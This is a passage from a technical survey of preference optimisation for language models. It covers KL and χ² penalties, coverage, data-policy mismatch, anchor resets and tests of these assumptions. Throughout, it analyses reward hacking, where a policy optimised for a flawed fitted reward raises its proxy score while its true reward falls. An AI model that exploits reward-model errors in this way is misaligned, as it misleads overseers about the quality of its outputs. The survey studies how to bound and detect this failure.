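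Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, so the goal falls towards its minimum. If the error's tail follows t^(−3), as in the earlier table, the average goal among responses scoring above 100 is about a millionth of its original value. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the tail alone does not determine how much harm optimisation does.

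### What a chi-squared limit guarantees

A limit on χ² needs neither independence nor a light tail. Suppose π uses only responses that the reference policy can give, and let ρ again be its density ratio. Since ρ − 1 averages zero under the reference,

E_π[X] − E_ref[X] = E_ref[(ρ − 1) · (X − E_ref[X])]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the two mean squares. This gives

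E_π[X] − E_ref[X] ≤ √(χ² · Var_ref(X))

The bound is useful whenever the error has finite variance under the reference policy. In the heavy-tailed example with a = 3, the variance is 0.75, so a policy with a χ² of 4.4 can gain at most 1.8 from the error. The policies in the earlier table gain far more because their χ² ranges from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶.

If a is below 2, the errors have infinite variance and a χ² limit fails too. Under that limit, the learner can put a total probability of roughly √(χ² · t^(−a)) on responses with errors above t. Multiplying by t gives a gain proportional to t^(1 − a/2), which grows without bound as t increases. A cap M on the density ratio still works, because the learner can then raise the average of the positive errors by at most a factor of M. Forward KL gives the weakest protection, since moving probability p onto a response adds at most −log(1 − p) to the divergence,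 however rare the response is.

| Measure that the developer limits | Condition on the error under the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | An upper bound |
| Reverse KL | A light upper tail |
| χ² | A finite variance |
| Density ratio | A finite mean |

The guarantee for χPO applies the same inequality to estimation error, which shrinks with more comparisons. A systematic error X remains however many comparisons are collected, and a policy can gain up to Var_ref(X)/(2β) from it after subtracting the penalty (β/2)χ².

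### Correlated proxies

A developer may find it easier to judge whether a fitted reward is broadly right than to estimate the variance of its error. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a fitted reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

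In the running example, the correlation is 0.82 even though C's score is completely wrong. "Always C" is the best policy under the fitted reward, but its true reward is 0, below the reference policy's 0.045, so this is a case of reward hacking.

To relate the correlation to performance, subtract each reward's average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Let G be a policy's gain over the reference in standardised true reward, Ĝ its gain in standardised fitted reward, and c the correlation. The standardised true reward equals c times the standardised fitted reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder with variance 1, which is uncorrelated with the fitted reward. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the remainder gives

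G ≥ c·Ĝ − √((1 − c²) · χ²)

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a slightly different bound by splitting the fitted reward instead of the true one:

G ≥ (1/c) · (Ĝ − √((1 − c²) · χ²))

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the lowest gain possible under any true reward with correlation c:

G ≥ c·Ĝ − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − Ĝ²)

The next table converts these bounds back to the original reward scale.

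| Policy | Actual gain in true reward | Simple bound | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.007 | −0.050 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Reverse KL | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| ½χ² | 0.245 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.245 |
| Density-ratio cap | 0.296 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.195 |

The bound of Liu and colleagues is exact for the ½χ² optimum because that policy's density ratio is linear in the fitted reward. χ² therefore equals Ĝ², and the subtracted term is zero. If the policy gives every response positive probability, its gain in true reward is the covariance of the true and fitted rewards under the reference policy, divided by β. Any positive correlation between the two rewards then guarantees an improvement, whatever form the error takes.

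In the example, this holds down to β = 0.055, where the policy stops answering A and its true reward peaks at 0.41. With a weaker penalty, overoptimisation sets in: the policy moves probability from B to C, and its fitted reward keeps rising towards 1 while its true reward falls to 0.

With many prompts, a fitted reward may correlate with the true one because some prompts are easier than others, but that doesn't help a learner choose between responses to the same prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound is never positive. These problems rely on reward differences between starting states, which correspond to prompts. No policy can change these differences, but subtracting the reference policy's average reward for each prompt removes them.

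Errors on rare responses also barely affect the correlation. If the reference gave C a probability of 0.0001 and the rest of C's probability went to A, the correlation would be 0.998, although C's score would be just as wrong. Responses that the reference never gives don't affect the correlation at all, so the theorems exclude policies that use them. Liu and colleagues add that c is generally unknown and that there is no principled way to choose it, a problem discussed in the later section on testing.

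### Does the reference policy have to be capable already?

A common objection is that a tight χ² limit helps only if the reference policy is already good. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and all others 0, and the reference gives good answers with total probability q. Raising this to p, without changing the relative probabilities among good answers or among bad ones, requires

√χ² ≈ (p − q)/√q

For p = 0.5, χ² is about 24 when q = 0.01 and about 250,000 when q = 10⁻⁶. If the gain under the fitted reward is p − q in both cases, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound guarantees a real improvement only when the standard deviation of the error is below about √q. This threshold is 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, and few reward models could plausibly meet the second.

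The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference is close to optimal, a policy with a non-negative bound is at least as close. If the reference is poor, the same bound may guarantee a policy that is only slightly better.

The objection has less force for skills that the reference model sometimes shows, because q is the total probability of all good answers. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, q = 0.01, even if each correct solution has a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰. The learner can make all of these solutions fifty times more likely with a moderate χ². The objection still holds for a skill that the model shows once in a million attempts.

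A tight limit is more restrictive for long answers. If a policy's χ² from the reference is 0.1 on each of 100 independent tokens, its χ² over the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800, while its reverse KL is at most 9.5. A developer could make the limit less restrictive by training in stages, using each new policy as the next reference. But the fitted reward would then have to correlate with the true one on the new policy's responses, and checking this would take new human judgements, which the offline setting rules out.

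## What if the reference policy did not generate the data?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that people compared responses from the reference policy. Public preference datasets often contain responses from other sources. The penalty then keeps the learner close to a policy other than the one that generated the compared responses.

### Where the compared responses come from

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO in the usual way, as training on fixed samples from π_ref. Many experiments do not match this description. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains four models from the Mistral and Llama families on the same public dataset, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 training examples). In standard DPO, each starting model serves as its own π_ref, and one fixed dataset cannot be a sample from four different models.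 Two of the four are first fine-tuned on another dataset, UltraChat-200k, so this step does not train them to imitate the compared responses either.

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) build comparisons from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They pair each correct answer with three wrong options from the same question, so no language model generated the responses. The response pairs in the safety experiment described earlier did not all come from the anchor either.

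### What the mismatch changes

Suppose the anchor still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but a different model, the data policy, generated the compared responses. The data policy gives C a probability of only 0.0001 and A a probability of 0.9099. At β = 0.25, the reverse KL optimum still gives C a probability of 0.259, because it depends only on the anchor and the true reward. Its density ratio for C is 26 relative to the anchor but about 2,600 relative to the data policy. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, there is an 82 per cent chance that C never appears.

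Writing μ for the data policy, the two ratios are related by

π/μ = (π/π_ref) · (π_ref/μ)

The penalty limits only the first factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, that factor is at most 55, but the second factor is 100 for C, so the limit relative to the data is 5,500. If the data policy never produces C, the second factor is infinite, and staying close to the anchor does not help, however close the policy stays.

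The next table repeats the earlier calculations for numerical scores, using the new data policy. Dividing a data factor by the number of samples gives an approximate bound on the penalised loss.

| Quantity at β = 0.25 | Data from the anchor | Data from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio of the reverse KL optimum to the data policy | 26 | 2,600 |
| Average density ratio of the same policy | 8 | 670 |
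| Data factor, reverse KL | 120 | 10,000 |
| Data factor, ½χ² | 12 | 410 |

The last row is the most damaging for the theory, since ½χ² was supposed to need no coverage factor. That result holds when the anchor is also the data policy, because C's probabilities under the two then cancel. Here the two policies differ, so a factor of 100 remains.

χPO loses part of its protection for the same reason. If the anchor never makes a response more than M times as likely as the data policy does, a policy's average density ratio to the data is at most M times its average ratio to the anchor. The amount by which χPO can overestimate itself after the penalty is then at most about ε√M + ε²M/β, up to constants, instead of ε + ε²/β. A moderate M weakens the guarantee without destroying it.

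A different data policy can also improve coverage. If a stronger model supplied the responses and gave A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the largest density ratio of the reverse KL optimum would fall from 26 to 4.3, and that of "always C" from 100 to 1.7. Mismatch is therefore harmful only when the data policy gives too little probability to responses that the benchmark uses. With text, however, the anchor may give another model's excellent answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which the reverse KL optimum can raise at most 55-fold at β = 0.25. A comparison involving that answer is then useful only if the learner can generalise from it to answers that the anchor does produce.

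The data policy also matters when no candidate reward is exactly right. For example, the earlier reward model's score depends only on whether a response is evasive, so B and C must have the same score. With unlimited comparisons from the original reference, the model scores both 0.55 above A, since most of the evidence concerns B. With comparisons from the stronger model, it scores them 0.82 above A. The two datasets would lead to the same reward in the limit under realizability.

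### Theorems that allow separate policies

Several theorems from earlier sections do not require the anchor to have generated the data. The guarantees of Zhan, Xiong, Agarwal and their colleagues depend instead on how well the data cover the benchmark, and Hao and colleagues require that the data policy can produce every response the anchor can.

The theorem of Cen and colleagues assumes a linear reward and measures coverage by how much the features of the compared responses differ. It separates the behaviour policy, the anchor, and a calibration policy that serves as the baseline. The anchor's probabilities do not appear in its coverage measures. One measure concerns the optimal policy, as single-policy coverage would suggest, and another concerns the policy that training returns, which nobody knows in advance. The paper bounds the second measure by a multiple of the inverse of the smallest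 eigenvalue of the feature-difference matrix, so in the worst case the comparisons must vary in every feature direction. If B and C each have their own feature, that eigenvalue drops from about 0.02 to 0.0002 when the other model supplies the data. The paper's bandit experiments use the same policy in all three roles, so they do not test the case where the policies differ.

Limits on what any learner can achieve also depend on the data policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for learning from comparisons sampled from the base policy. They state that if another language model produced the responses, the bound should use that model's coverage.

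### Changing the anchor to fit the data

A developer who has the compared responses but not the model that generated them can fine-tune on those responses and use the result as the reference policy. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes this as one way to estimate the behaviour policy, but notes that a learner kept close to a mediocre behaviour policy may be too conservative.

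Another option is to penalise departure from several anchors at once. Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, study exact solutions and sample complexity for this setting. The case of two anchors with equal weights is easy to work out. If the penalty is β times the average of the two reverse KL divergences, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ √(π_1(y|x) · π_2(y|x)) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

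The two anchors act like a single anchor proportional to their geometric mean, so a response has zero probability if either anchor assigns it zero probability. With forward KL, the effective anchor is instead their arithmetic mean, and a response keeps some probability even if only one anchor assigns it any.

The next table compares three reverse KL anchors in the running example when C has a probability of 0.0001 in the data.

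| Anchor, β = 0.25 | Probability of C | Largest density ratio to the data policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 2,600 | 0.42 |
| Original model and data policy, equal weights | 0.034 | 340 | 0.24 |
| Data policy | 0.0035 | 35 | 0.21 |

Anchoring to the data policy restores the earlier level of coverage but halves the reward of the optimal policy. Using both anchors is a poor compromise here because it gains little reward and still relies on C ten times as heavily as anchoring to the data policy alone would.

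### When the anchor ranks a pair wrongly

Yuan and colleagues study a more specific conflict between anchor and data. For a compared pair, define the margin of a policy as the log-probability it gives the winner minus the log-probability it gives the loser. Write Δ for the margin of the policy under training and Δ_ref for the anchor's. DPO's update on the pair is proportional to

σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref))

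The anchor ranks the pair wrongly when Δ_ref is negative. In the paper's example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The policy still assigns the loser a higher probability, but because its margin is 2 above the anchor's, the weight is only 0.12. Without the anchor's margin, the weight would be 0.73. The paper calls this early loss of training signal "premature satisfaction".

The paper fixes this by replacing Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). The DPO loss stays the same on pairs that the anchor ranks correctly, and the anchor drops out of the loss on the others. The paper calls this method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. Song and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated method.

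Even strong reference policies often rank responses wrongly. On UltraFeedback, a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training gave the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one in about 45 per cent of pairs. Length may be part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long, detailed winner can have a lower probability than a short loser under almost any model.

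However, the KL penalty is meant to produce the behaviour that Yuan and colleagues treat as a failure. In the running example at β = 0.25, DPO's exact optimum answers A with probability 0.43 and C with probability 0.26. It ranks this pair wrongly by their standard, but it is the best policy for the penalised objective. Hybrid-DPO has a different optimum. When the original reference is both the anchor and the data policy, the policy class is unrestricted and votes are unlimited, it answers C about 82 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is 0.89. Its reverse KL from the anchor is about 3.5, compared with 0.92 for DPO. DPO could reach the same reward by lowering β to about 0.13. A comparison at equal β therefore cannot show whether a higher reward comes from a better training signal or a weaker penalty.

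The cleanest experiment in the paper has this problem. It trained models with DPO and Hybrid-DPO from the same Llama 3 checkpoint with identical settings. The DPO model ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.4 per cent for the Hybrid-DPO model. An automated judge preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers in 55.9 per cent of direct comparisons. The researchers tuned β for the main results, but tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

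In those main results, a version that also uses a stronger anchor and an added margin improves on DPO by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms. Without these two additions, the gain on the Llama models falls from 8.9 percentage points to 4.7, so clipping the anchor's margin accounts for about half of it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the change can amplify label noise. If the anchor is right and the annotator made a mistake, Hybrid-DPO trains the policy more strongly towards the wrong response than DPO does.

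### Losses that update or drop the anchor

Two earlier methods responded to the same difficulty. TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and co-authors, updates the anchor during training so that it follows the policy. SimPO, introduced in 2024, uses no anchor and trains directly on the policy's own margin. Meng and co-authors proposed it partly because, after DPO training, the implicit reward and the model's probabilities ordered pairs the same way only about half the time.

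Yuan and colleagues compared the two with DPO and with their own method. The table gives the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, as percentages adjusted for answer length. A GPT-4 model was both the opponent and the judge.

| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed anchor | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO, updated anchor | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
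| SimPO, no anchor | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Hybrid-DPO, full version | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

The two older methods, SimPO and TR-DPO, both beat DPO with a fixed anchor in all four settings. SimPO did better than TR-DPO on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama, so the results do not show whether it is better to remove the anchor, as SimPO does, or to update it, as TR-DPO does. The paper also cites work that found training without an anchor to be less robust.

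Training without the anchor still requires coverage. Agarwal and colleagues showed that removing the anchor changes the policy that training aims at. In the running example, that policy answers C 87 per cent of the time, so if the data policy gave C a probability of 0.0001, the density ratio for C would be 8,700.

### Moving the data policy

If new comparisons are available during training, the data policy can change while the anchor stays fixed. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version in which, each round, the learner samples pairs from its current policy, obtains votes on them and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch, always with the original model as anchor. The data policy differs from the anchor after the first round, but this mismatch is useful.

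In the running example, 1,000 pairs from the reference include 18 comparisons of A with C. If the first round brings the policy close to the penalised optimum, the next 1,000 pairs include about 220. Better data lead to a better policy, which produces better data. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

They prove it for policies of the form π_0 · exp(θ·φ), suitably normalised, with known features φ and weights θ whose distance from zero is at most R. Their coverage constant C compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy, taking the worst sampling policy within distance R of the target. To find the target's weights to within ε, with β of about 1/R and ignoring constants and most logarithms,

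- an offline learner needs at least C/ε² comparisons in the worst case
- the on-policy learner needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these are 100,000 and about 3,900. Coverage still matters for the on-policy learner, because each batch must exceed roughly C before improvement is guaranteed. But C is no longer multiplied by the 1/ε² needed for high accuracy.

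The same paper shows that a well-chosen fixed data source can help too. If half of each batch comes from a distribution designed in advance to make the features as informative as possible, two rounds are enough and C drops out of the bound. With one feature per response, that design would sample responses A, B and C equally often. Computing it requires going through the possible responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for open-ended text. The principle is still relevant to data collection, because the anchor is often a poor data policy even when it is a sensible anchor.

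### Coverage collapse and anchor resets

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite choice, moving the anchor. Its theory concerns online training, where the learner samples responses from its current policy and observes the reward of each, without human comparisons or a fixed dataset. "Coverage" also has a different meaning here. It is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the current policy gives an optimal response, so a high number is bad.

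Their first theorem shows that REINFORCE, the basic method of following the gradient of average reward, can make the best response exponentially rare before making it common again. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, rewards no greater than 1 and a base model whose coverage is at most 6, meaning that it gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. The theorem assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, the gradients are exact and the learning rate α is at most 1/5. The KL penalty to the base model may have any strength or be absent. If the policy trained on this problem stays within ε of the highest possible reward from step T onwards, then its coverage was exp(Θ(1/√ε)) at some earlier step, and T is at least proportional to that coverage divided by α√ε.

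A smaller case shows how reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 and current probabilities of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. The gradient for each response's parameter is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, 0.825. This gives −0.083 for A, 0.056 for B and 0.026 for C. The best response, C, becomes less probable because its parameter grows more slowly than the probability-weighted average, 0.038. B's parameter grows faster than C's only because B is already more common. In the theorem's construction this effect is extreme, and once the best response is rare, its gradient is tiny.

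The KL penalty is too weak to prevent the collapse, because a policy can come within ε of the highest reward only if β is at most of order ε. At β = 0.01, a 22,000-fold drop in C's probability relative to the anchor raises C's effective reward by only 0.1.

The proposed remedy is to reset the anchor to the latest policy and repeat. With exact optimisation in each round, the policy after t rounds is

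π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

and its shortfall from the highest reward is at most β · log(C_base)/t, where C_base is the base model's coverage. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the step small, and the steps add up. In the running example at β = 1, one round raises the average reward only from 0.055 to 0.094, but ten rounds raise it to 0.97.

Real training solves each round only approximately. The second theorem allows for this if the reverse KL from each round's policy to its exact target is at most

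1/(64 · C_base · T² · log(eT))

where T is now the number of rounds. The final shortfall is then at most β · log(2C_base)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. The tolerance is severe. With C_base = 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, training needs 249 rounds, each accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that a version of the common algorithm PPO can meet the tolerance with a number of gradient steps proportional to 1/ε³, for policies and rewards linear in fixed features.

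Exponential and polynomial step counts differ most clearly at high accuracy. At ε = 0.01 and α = 1/5, with hidden constants set to 1, the lower bound for REINFORCE and the upper bound for the version with resets are both about a million steps. In the paper's simulation, which used a modified version of the difficult problem, resetting the anchor every 100 steps avoided the long plateau seen with a fixed anchor.

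Huang, Jiang and colleagues add that online DPO with a fixed anchor is prone to the same collapse, because it has the same optimum as the penalised objective. This argument is less complete than their theorem about REINFORCE. It also seems to conflict with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove for online DPO, but the two results measure different things. Kim and colleagues assume that the learner fully minimises a convex loss in each round, and they require a batch size above a coverage threshold that can grow exponentially with R. Since R is about 1/β, the threshold can become very large when β is small enough to bring the penalised optimum close to the highest reward.

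The papers also disagree about resets. Kim and colleagues warn against them because repeated rounds concentrate the policy on the highest-reward response. At β = 0.25 in the running example, C's probability is 0.26 after one round, 0.84 after two and above 0.99 after four. This is a success if the benchmark is the highest true reward, but not if it is the penalised optimum for the original anchor. Kim and colleagues show that learners that train on reward differences can move the anchor without changing the target if they subtract the implicit reward already learned.

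If an offline learner resets the reference to its current policy after each round, keeps the same fitted reward and solves each round exactly, K rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/K. The resets may make optimisation easier, but they add no new votes, and the policy moves further from the data each time. If answer C has a fitted reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a second round more than triples how often the policy gives it.

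## How can the assumptions be tested on a real model and dataset?

A developer can compute the distance between a trained policy and its reference, one of the few computable quantities in this theory, because both models assign an exact probability to any text. Other assumptions concern things that nobody observes directly, such as the true reward or the policy that generated a public dataset, so testing them requires new labels or an indirect argument. Most tests can provide evidence against an assumption but cannot confirm it, because a finite sample may miss the responses for which the assumption fails.

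In the next table, "published" marks a measurement that a paper reports for language models or reward models, and "proposal" marks one that follows from the theory's definitions.

| Assumption | Measurement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The reference covers the trained policy | Log density ratios on the policy's samples | Published |
| The comparisons cover the policy's responses in feature space | φᵀΣ⁻¹φ on reward-model features | Proposal |
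| The reference can produce good responses | Pass-at-k and best-of-N curves | Published |
| One policy is both data policy and anchor | Likelihoods of dataset responses and fresh samples | Proposal |
| One reward explains the votes | Repeated votes on sets of three responses | Proposal |
| The reward stays accurate where the policy moves | New labels, binned by density ratio | Proposal |
| The reward's error has a light tail | Tail plots | Published, for reward scores only |
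| Loss depends on coverage | Removing comparisons in steps | Proposal |

### How far has the policy moved?

The developer samples responses from the trained policy without lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens, since either would change the policy under test. The log density ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log ρ(y) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

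The average log-ratio over the samples is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. In the running example, the reverse KL optimum at β = 0.25 has log-ratios of −0.75 for A, 1.25 for B and 3.25 for C. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.92, but 43 per cent of samples give a negative value, and an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.16.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise by replacing the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. The estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is never higher. The method substantially reduced the variance when they compared a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews. A popular alternative adds 1/ρ − 1 to each log-ratio,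 which keeps every value non-negative, but its variance was unbounded in some cases.

Coverage numbers average the density ratio itself, and Jensen's inequality connects this average to the KL divergence:

E_π[ρ] = E_π[exp(log ρ)] ≥ exp(E_π[log ρ]) = exp(KL)

A KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy implies that the trained policy's average density ratio is at least 22,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best possible regret guarantee relative to a benchmark policy is proportional to √(C·ε²), where C is the benchmark's average density ratio and ε² is the mean squared reward error under the reference. If C is 22,000, ε must be below 0.0007 to keep this expression below 0.1. A KL this large is evidence against all-policy coverage, because the learner could choose the trained policy. Single-policy coverage may still hold, since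 the benchmark can be a different policy.

The exp(KL) bound can be far below the actual average density ratio. Suppose log ρ is normally distributed under the trained policy with a mean of 10. If that policy can produce every response the reference can, 1/ρ must average 1 under it, so the variance must be 20. The average density ratio is then e²⁰, or about 485 million. Averaging ρ over samples does not reliably estimate this, because half of the average comes from responses with log-ratios above 30, which make up only four in a million of the policy's outputs.

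### What a finite sample can bound

The largest density ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the largest ratio overall. Two policies can be almost identical except that the first gives a particular response once in a million attempts, while the reference gives it with probability 10⁻³⁰. The first policy's largest ratio is then at least 10²⁴, but the chance of seeing the response among a thousand samples is 0.1 per cent, so no test on those samples can reliably distinguish the two policies.

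An upper bound on the density ratio has to come from how the policy was built. For example, best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. It cannot return any response more than N times as often as the reference does, so its density ratio is at most N.

Sampling has a similar limit when estimating the probability of a kind of response, such as a complete answer. A developer can compute the probability of one exact string, but a complete answer may be worded in countless ways, so the developer has to estimate the total probability by counting samples. If none of 1,000 reference samples is a complete answer, the total probability is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher probability would produce at least one complete answer in more than 95 per cent of sets of 1,000 samples. If the trained policy gives complete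 answers 30 per cent of the time, the density ratio for the whole group is then at least 100. The ratio could also be ten million, because the samples give no lower limit on the reference probability.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that samples can bound. Their coverage profile is the probability, under one policy, that its density ratio to another is at least N. If none of 1,000 samples from the trained policy reaches N, this probability is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. When reward errors are at most 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

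average absolute error under π ≤ √(N·ε²) + P_π(ρ ≥ N)

For N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.103. Responses with ratios above 100 contribute at most 0.003 of this, however large their ratios are. A developer can therefore limit the damage from reward errors without knowing the largest ratio, but still has to measure ε.

The coverage profile also provides information that the KL divergence does not. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with a known data distribution and tracked how well each model covered it. The KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether N attempts would include a success. The KL divergence at the end of training also grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not.

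### Coverage in the reward model's features

To measure coverage by features instead of density ratios, a developer can use the last hidden layer of the reward model, whose values it combines in a weighted sum to produce the score. The procedure applies the coverage measure of Zhu and colleagues:

1. For each compared pair, subtract one response's feature vector from the other's.
2. Average the products of these differences with themselves to obtain the matrix Σ, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that Σ has an inverse.
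3. For a sample from the trained policy and a baseline sample for the same prompt, compute φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is the difference between their features.

Without the added identity matrix, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ averages to the number of features over the dataset's own pairs, so values for other pairs can be compared with that number. With n votes, the standard error of a fitted reward gap is at least about 2√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ/n). For 4,096 features and 60,000 votes, this lower bound is about 0.5 for a typical pair from the dataset. If φᵀΣ⁻¹φ were around 400,000 for policy samples, the bound would be about 5 and the votes would hardly constrain their rewards, which would be evidence against coverage.

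The measure can be small even when density ratios are enormous. Suppose a policy always writes one particular complete answer, and the reference gives that exact text with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the density ratio is 10³⁰. If completeness is the only feature, the answer differs from A by 1 in that feature and Σ is 0.059, as in the earlier calculation, so φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is only 17. The exact wording doesn't affect this value because the reward depends only on completeness.

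Kim and colleagues prove that their coverage constant, which depends on how much the features vary, never exceeds the largest density ratio. For the reverse KL optimum at β = 0.25, the constant is 5.6 and the largest ratio is 26. The constant is less suitable for testing a policy that has collapsed onto one response. The features of "Always C" don't vary, so its constant is zero even if the data contain almost nothing about C. Comparing each policy sample with a baseline sample avoids this problem.

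A low value is weak evidence of safety. If the reward model's features do not reflect the mistake in a flawed answer, that answer and a sound one have the same φ, and both look well covered. Fine-tuning the whole network on different comparisons would also change the features. Developers can check whether Σ is reliable by computing the average on comparisons not used to estimate it. If that average is far above the number of features, there are too few comparisons to estimate Σ.

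### Can the reference produce good responses?

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The developer samples n responses per prompt from the reference, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong responses)/(ways to choose k of all n)

before averaging over prompts. If correct responses have a total reference probability of q, then the reference policy restricted to correct responses has a density ratio of exactly 1/q on all of them. Pass-at-k therefore measures the coverage of a perfect benchmark. In the running example, q is 0.01 for complete answers, so the ratio is 100 and pass-at-100 is 63 per cent.

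Huang, Jiang and colleagues average 1/q over prompts and show that the probability of N samples all missing the optimal responses is at most this average divided by N. The average is much harder to estimate than the pass-at-N curve. Suppose q is 0.1 for 99 per cent of prompts and one in a million for the rest. Pass-at-1,000 is then 99 per cent, but the average of 1/q is about 10,000, almost all of it from the hardest 1 per cent. If a prompt has no successes in 1,000 samples, a developer can conclude that 1/q is above about 330, but not how far above. A curve that levels off well below 100 per cent is evidence of poor coverage on the remaining prompts.

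Replacing the answer checker with the fitted reward turns pass-at-k into best-of-N, which also depends on reward errors. Huang, Block and colleagues bound its loss, for rewards up to 1 and ignoring constants, by

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term falls with more samples because a good response is more likely to appear. The second rises because the reward model is also more likely to select a bad response that it overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt on standard sets of mathematics and science questions and selected among them with four reward models. With Mistral-7B as the reference and N = 8,192, one reward model lowered accuracy on the MATH problems by 20 per cent relative to a single sample, and another raised it by 133 per cent. The reference was the same, so the difference came from the reward models. Computing both curves from the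 same samples separates the two causes of failure, because the checker's curve depends only on coverage.

A correct final answer may follow from faulty reasoning, so Chen and colleagues distinguish coverage of answers from coverage of whole responses, which can be much worse. Open-ended prompts have no answer checker, so people must judge whether a response meets some standard, and the curve depends on that standard. A good curve also does not show that the offline dataset contains good responses, or that the policy will keep producing them during training. Repeating the measurement on intermediate checkpoints would detect the coverage collapse described earlier.

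### Did the reference generate the data?

If the dataset's responses are samples from π_ref, they should be indistinguishable from new samples. For each prompt, the developer draws 19 new responses from π_ref and ranks them together with one dataset response by their total log-probability under π_ref. If the assumption holds, the dataset response will be the least likely of the 20 for about 5 per cent of prompts. The expected count over 1,000 prompts is 50, give or take 14, so a count of 100 would be strong evidence that at least some of the dataset's responses came from another source.

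Dataset responses can also rank too high. This happens if somebody sampled them at a lower temperature, or if π_ref was fine-tuned on them.

The ranking can miss a mismatch when different responses have similar likelihoods. Suppose the reference gives each of two answers half the time, and the data policy always gives the first. Both answers then have the same likelihood under the reference, so the ranking can't detect the mismatch.

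Comparing π_ref with a second model can help test whether π_ref generated the data. Chen and colleagues measure the share of dataset responses to which a rival model gives at least N times the probability that the model under examination gives. They use this measure to choose among checkpoints, picking the one whose largest share against any rival is smallest. The same measure can be used to test π_ref. If π_ref generated the data, the ratio of the rival's probability to π_ref's averages at most 1 over the dataset's responses, so on average no more than one response in N can have a ratio of N or above.

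Suppose the rival in the running example is the stronger model from the previous section, which answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It is 60 times as likely as the reference to answer C. If the reference generated the responses, at most 2 per cent of them could have a ratio of rival to reference probability above 50, and in fact 1 per cent would. If the stronger model generated them, 60 per cent would. The rival must not have been trained on these responses, since memorising them would raise the probabilities it gives them.

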